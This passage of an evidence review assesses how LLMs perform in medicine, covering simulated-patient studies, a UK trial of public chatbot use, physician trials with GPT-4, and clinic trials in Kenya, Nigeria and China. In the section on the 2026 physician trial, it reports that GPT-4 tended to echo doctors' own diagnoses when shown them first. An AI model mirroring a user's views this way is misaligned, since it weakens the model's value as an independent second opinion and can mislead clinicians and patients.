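The two studies covered different diagnoses, so their scores are not directly comparable. Still, a system that outperforms physicians at both diagnosis and ordering procedures has overcome the problems that Hager and colleagues found, which now look more like limits of Llama 2 than of LLMs in general.

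However, MIRA questioned another LLM instead of a real patient, and that LLM's answers had to follow the history in the discharge summary. As in the Boston emergency study, a clinician had already taken that history, but here perhaps with the final diagnosis in mind. Sivanathan and colleagues add that the study excluded cases with incomplete documentation. They also note that Ferber and colleagues concede that real emergency patients may tell their story in a less orderly way than the simulated one did. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, the cardiologist Eric Topol also sees many reasons to treat the findings as preliminary and unlike real-world medicine.

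Incomplete information may also still be a problem for newer models. In an April 2026 Mass General Brigham study reported by TechTarget, LLMs gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had comprehensive data, but they failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The o1-preview model did much better than this on the published cases that Brodeur and colleagues used, so the result may depend heavily on the model, the cases and the scoring.

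### Members of the public with a chatbot

LLMs had already struggled in simulated conversations with patients. Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested four of them in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, and Harvard Medical School described their performance in more realistic situations as "Not that great".

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with human users. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and paid them £2.25 each. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best level of care for each, on a five-point scale. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

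Each participant read one or two scenarios and imagined being the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants then decided what care to seek, if any, and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each had to consult a different LLM: GPT-4o (one of the models behind MIRA), Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

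The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in under 44.2%.

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of listing a relevant condition compared with the LLM users. The control group and the LLM users did not differ significantly on disposition. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

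The conversations show where the information went missing:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when alone | Mentioned one in conversation with the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Part of the loss came from what users told the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out important information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be stress, which limited what the model could suggest.

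The models made mistakes of their own. In two of the 30 conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. In another, it recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

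The rest of the loss came when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final lists, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better, so users had little ability to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used the trial's data to estimate the size of each loss. Accuracy on conditions fell by 12 points when the model received a patient's own wording in a single message instead of the doctors' text. It fell by another 19 points when the exchange became a conversation, and by the remaining 30 when the user had to give the final answer. The first two figures depend on the order of the steps, and the researchers intend the split only as a rough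 guide. If it is about right, better benchmarks could capture only half of the gap, because the other half depends on what people do with the advice.

### Whether exam questions predicted the users' results

In the same trial, Bean and colleagues also tested directly whether exam scores predicted how well people did with the models. They selected 236 MedQA questions on the same conditions as the ten scenarios and gave them to the three models. For each of the 30 pairs of model and scenario, they compared the model's score on the related questions with the results of the people who had used that model for that scenario.

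The models' MedQA scores were largely uncorrelated with their users' scores. The models mostly passed the usual 60% mark on the matched questions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. The model scored higher than its users in all 30 comparisons for conditions and in 26 of 30 for disposition.

This is the best evidence in this section against using exam scores to predict how well a chatbot will help the public, but the test was small, with only about 24 questions per scenario, so the individual scores are noisy. All three models were also fairly capable, and a correlation is hard to detect when most of the scores are high. In this test, more knowledge of a topic didn't reliably lead to better results for users, but a model with very little medical knowledge might still have served them worse.

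LLM-simulated users were also a poor substitute for real ones. In 300 simulated conversations, they named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time, well above the human results. Their scores on conditions were unrelated to those of real users, and their scores on disposition were only weakly related. MIRA's patients were also simulated, which is a reason for caution about its results.

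One objection to the trial is that the participants weren't ill. Someone with a terrifying headache may try harder than someone earning £2.25, and can answer questions about the pain that the scenario doesn't cover. But the participants had a clear written description of their symptoms, which real patients don't. The control group was also acting, for the same pay, and still named relevant conditions more often, so low effort might explain poor results overall but doesn't easily explain why the people with LLMs did worse.

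The choice of measure matters more. Patients usually need to know where to go more than they need a diagnosis, and the gap between the models and their users was much smaller on that question, partly because the models weren't very good at it. Even when given the whole case, they disagreed with the doctors' choice 44% of the time, although an answer one step away on the five-point scale also counted as wrong.

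The three models are also old, dating from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit. A model that asks better questions could recover some of what users left out. AMIE, which ran on a newer model, questioned real clinic patients well. But a physician supervised those chats, and the patients went on to see a clinician, so they didn't have to decide alone which of AMIE's suggestions to believe.

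## Whether care improves when clinicians use the models

Both sides can accept that LLMs know a lot of medicine, but they disagree about whether patients benefit from that knowledge. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, members of the public who used LLMs failed to benefit from much of it. Clinicians should do better, since they know which facts matter and can often recognize a bad suggestion.

Researchers have tested whether care improves when clinicians use the models, first on written cases and then in working clinics. Most results are process measures, and far fewer studies have tracked patient outcomes.

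### Doctors working on written cases

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six unpublished diagnostic cases. o1-preview later scored 97% on the same cases. All the doctors could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored all of this without knowing which doctors could use GPT-4.

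The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92% with a prompt that the researchers had refined.

A second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025), tested 92 doctors on five cases about management, meaning decisions about treatment, tests and follow-up. The doctors received the information in stages. This time GPT-4 helped, and doctors who had it averaged 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for the others. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone, and took about two minutes longer per case than doctors without it.

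Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), reused the six diagnostic cases in a study of 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up to work alongside a doctor. One group saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, pasted their answers into the system with the case, and could then revise them. The system also compared the doctor's analysis with its own and pointed out where they disagreed.

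| Trial | Doctors without GPT-4 | Doctors with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis, 50 doctors (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, 92 doctors (2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, 70 doctors (2026) | 75% | 85% (model first), 82% (doctor first) | 87% |

The 2024 scores are medians and the others are averages. The 2026 paper reports 90% for GPT-4 alone in its abstract but 87% in its results section.

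In the first two trials, GPT-4 helped doctors with management but not with diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, suggests that this may be due to differences in the task, the available information, the scoring, or how the doctors used the model. Scoring probably explains some of it. In the management cases, doctors earned points for good ideas and lost none for bad ones, which favors longer answers. When the researchers adjusted for answer length, the gain fell from 6.5 percentage points to 3.7, though it remained statistically significant. Doctors also had more room to improve on management, where they scored 36% without GPT-4, compared with 74% on diagnosis.

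Some of the contrast may also be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval in the 2024 trial ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so the trial can't rule out a gain as large as the one on management.

It is harder to explain why the doctors in the 2024 trial did so much worse than the model they were using. Goh and colleagues suggested that better prompts might have helped, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, points out that the trial didn't test any of the proposed explanations.

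The 2026 trial gives some evidence that how doctors use the model matters. GPT-4 alone and unaided doctors each scored about the same as in the 2024 trial, but doctors scored 7 to 10 points higher with the model than without it. One likely reason is that the procedure had them paste in the whole case, so they got the model's full analysis. In the 2024 trial, doctors chose what to ask.

This comparison has weaknesses, though. No group in the 2026 trial used ordinary ChatGPT, and its doctors had more experience with AI (about 39% used it at least weekly, compared with 16% in 2024). The 75% baseline also comes from the first answers of the doctors who later got a second opinion. They knew they could revise those answers, so they may not have tried as hard.

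Whether the doctor or GPT-4 went first made no significant difference to the overall score. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. When the doctor went first, GPT-4 tended to repeat the doctor's ideas, which made it less useful as a second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them, and 3% of the time when it was not. After doctors read the model's opinion, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

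Doctors with GPT-4 did not outscore GPT-4 alone in any of the three trials. In a clinic, though, the model depends on the clinician for the facts of the case.

### A randomized trial in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far of whether patients benefit. The trial took place at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a private company. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of these officers to work with or without a tool called AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025.

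AI Consult runs GPT-4o inside the electronic medical record. It checks the clinician's entries during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. Clinicians don't have to prompt it, and they can ignore its advice. It cost about four US cents per patient.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group the clinician was in.

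Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The odds of failure were 102 to 4,591 with the model and 94 to 4,560 without it, a raw odds ratio of 1.08. The odds were therefore 8% higher with the model before adjustment and 23% lower after it (adjusted odds ratio 0.77).

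The two figures point in opposite directions, and the paper doesn't explain why. The most likely reason is that the adjustment accounts for each patient's clinic and clinician, and the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the model group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585.

A made-up example shows how this could reverse the result. Suppose one clinic has sicker patients, and treatment there fails for 4% of them without the model and 3% with it. At another clinic, the rates are 2% and 1.5%. The model lowers the failure rate at both clinics, but if three quarters of the model group and only one quarter of the control group go to the first clinic, the overall failure rates are 2.6% with the model and 2.5% without it. A few clinicians with unusually many failures could have a similar effect.

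The adjusted figure is therefore probably the better guide, but it is not evidence that the model worked, because its confidence interval includes no effect. The interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, so a large increase in failures is unlikely and a modest benefit is quite possible. Agweyu and colleagues put the absolute effect at five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A reduction of 13 would be surprisingly large, given that only about 20 in 1,000 control patients had a failure.

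The trial was too small to establish whether the tool reduces treatment failures. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. They attribute the lack of precision partly to a lower failure rate than they had anticipated, but the control group's rate was 2.0%, the same rate they had assumed when calculating the sample size. The bigger problem seems to be that halving failures was too much to expect from a tool that gives advice.

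Hospital admissions and deaths were even rarer, affecting 14 patients in the model group and 17 in the control group. A trial could need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events.

### Better notes and ignored alerts

The process measures in the same trial were much more favorable. The expert panel reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and rated those from the model group higher on every criterion. The model group's odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the note.

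Some of this improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. Clinicians could copy the system's suggestions into the record, so a note could improve without any change in how they examined or treated the patient. The trial also found no significant difference in several decisions, including whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly for patients with a fever, diagnosed high blood pressure in adults who had it, and referred malnourished children. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, which is more than the model cost to run.

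Clinicians also often failed to act on the model's most serious warnings. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. About 4% of the alerts contained advice that was at least somewhat unsafe, so clinicians had reason to check it, but this can't explain most of the advice they didn't follow.

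Even good advice that clinicians follow may not change patients' outcomes much in primary care. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions seen there get better on their own. Another researcher, Bilal Mateen, calls the trial's results "reassuring but also sobering".

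### The earlier study in the same clinics

An earlier study at Penda had given a more optimistic picture. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared almost 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult between January and April 2025. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees were among the authors. (The later trial had Gates Foundation funding. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial itself.)

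Independent physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main part of the study, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those clinicians' patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. This difference was not statistically significant, and Penda had reached fewer than 40% of the patients.

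Although their headlines seem to conflict, both studies found better notes, and neither found a clear benefit for patients. The earlier study also shows that the quality of notes and patients' outcomes can be only weakly related. Its figures imply that reviewers found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, yet about 96% of the patients whom Penda reached said they felt better. Either most of these errors made little difference within a week, or the reviewers were stricter than the patients' health required. Pairs of reviewers who rated the same visit also agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance.

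The earlier study did more to get clinicians to use the tool. During its first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts resolved them only slightly more often than those who couldn't, and the reduction in treatment errors was a statistically insignificant 4%. Penda then began coaching clinicians individually and showing them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to about 20%. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it is a better guide to what happens when a clinic introduces the tool without extra encouragement. A trial with intensive coaching might have found a larger effect.

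The earlier study may also have made the later trial harder to interpret. The study ended on April 18, 2025, and the trial began enrolling patients four days later. Because the trial used a new random assignment, some clinicians in its control group had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared. If that learning lasted, it would have made the trial's two groups more alike.

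### Reviewers and on-site physicians in Nigeria

A study at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria tested more directly whether better notes mean better care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, read an LLM's comments on it, and revised the plan if they wished. According to the study's registration, Abaluck's *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, a fully trained physician also saw the patient, took charge of treatment, and reviewed the worker's notes from before and after the feedback without knowing which was which.

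Health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and were very satisfied with the advice. Whether the changes were improvements depended on who was judging:

- Academic physicians, who read a sample of the notes afterwards, rated the revised plans more favorably.
- The on-site physicians, who had examined the same patients, saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment.
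- Laboratory tests gave mixed results. After the feedback, workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more negative tests for anemia and urinary tract infections. They did not detect significantly more cases of the three conditions.

Like the LLM, the academic reviewers saw only what the health worker had written. If the notes leave out something important, a plan can fit them well and still be wrong for the patient. The on-site physicians could notice such an omission. They could also make mistakes, and a physician's habits may differ from the guidelines, but the laboratory results don't suggest that they were overlooking a large improvement.

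The health workers also had trouble telling good advice from bad. They followed recommendations that matched the physician's decision only slightly more often than those that didn't. Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such support is "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries.

This is a reason to be cautious about the earlier Penda study and the note ratings in the Kenyan trial, since both relied on reviewers who hadn't seen the patients. But two clinics are a small sample, and a stronger model or better-trained health workers might produce different results.

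### Chatbots that talk to patients first

Two large randomized trials in China tested chatbots that talk to patients directly. They are sometimes cited alongside the Kenyan trial, but neither measured whether patients got healthier.

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, enrolled 2,069 patients who were about to see one of 111 specialists at two hospitals. Some first spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot, which asked about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist. Their consultations averaged 3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41 minutes for patients who hadn't used it. Consultations were as short for patients who used the chatbot on their own as for those who had help from staff.

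Specialists rated the chatbot's reports at 3.69 out of 5 for helping coordinate care, compared with 1.73 for the control group's. But the control reports gave only the patient's age and sex, so almost any summary would have been more useful. Patients who had used the chatbot also found it easier to communicate with the doctor, though they knew which group they were in.

The researchers found no systematic differences between the groups in what doctors wrote about the examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They take this as a sign that doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it also means the trial gives no evidence of better medical decisions or more accurate care. The chatbot did save specialists time, which matters in crowded hospitals.

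Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, recruited 2,113 people from 11 provinces. Everyone used the same chatbot, and half first received short lessons on how to talk to it. Raters judged from the conversations how well each person understood their own health needs, and those who had taken the lessons averaged 2.95, compared with 2.34 for the rest. No group received ordinary care, partly because there were too few primary care doctors. The trial therefore can't show whether the chatbot is better than no chatbot, but it is evidence that a little training helps people use one, which is relevant to the trouble that Bean and colleagues' participants had.

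### Adoption by clinicians

Kung and colleagues' 2023 forecast that LLMs would soon affect clinical medicine at large looks more accurate about adoption than about patients' health. By September 2023, GPT-4 was drafting replies to patients' messages at nine clinics of UCHealth, a large US health system, according to *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*. Penda added its first LLM tool to its medical records in February 2024, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. In the three trials with written cases, the share of doctors who used AI at least weekly rose from 16% in late 2023 to 39% about a year later, although people who volunteer for such trials may be unusually interested in AI. Goh and colleagues noted in their management trial that much of the early use was clerical, including patient messages and software that listens to visits. Clinicians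 can find such tools useful without their patients getting healthier, so rapid adoption is weak evidence that the models improve care.
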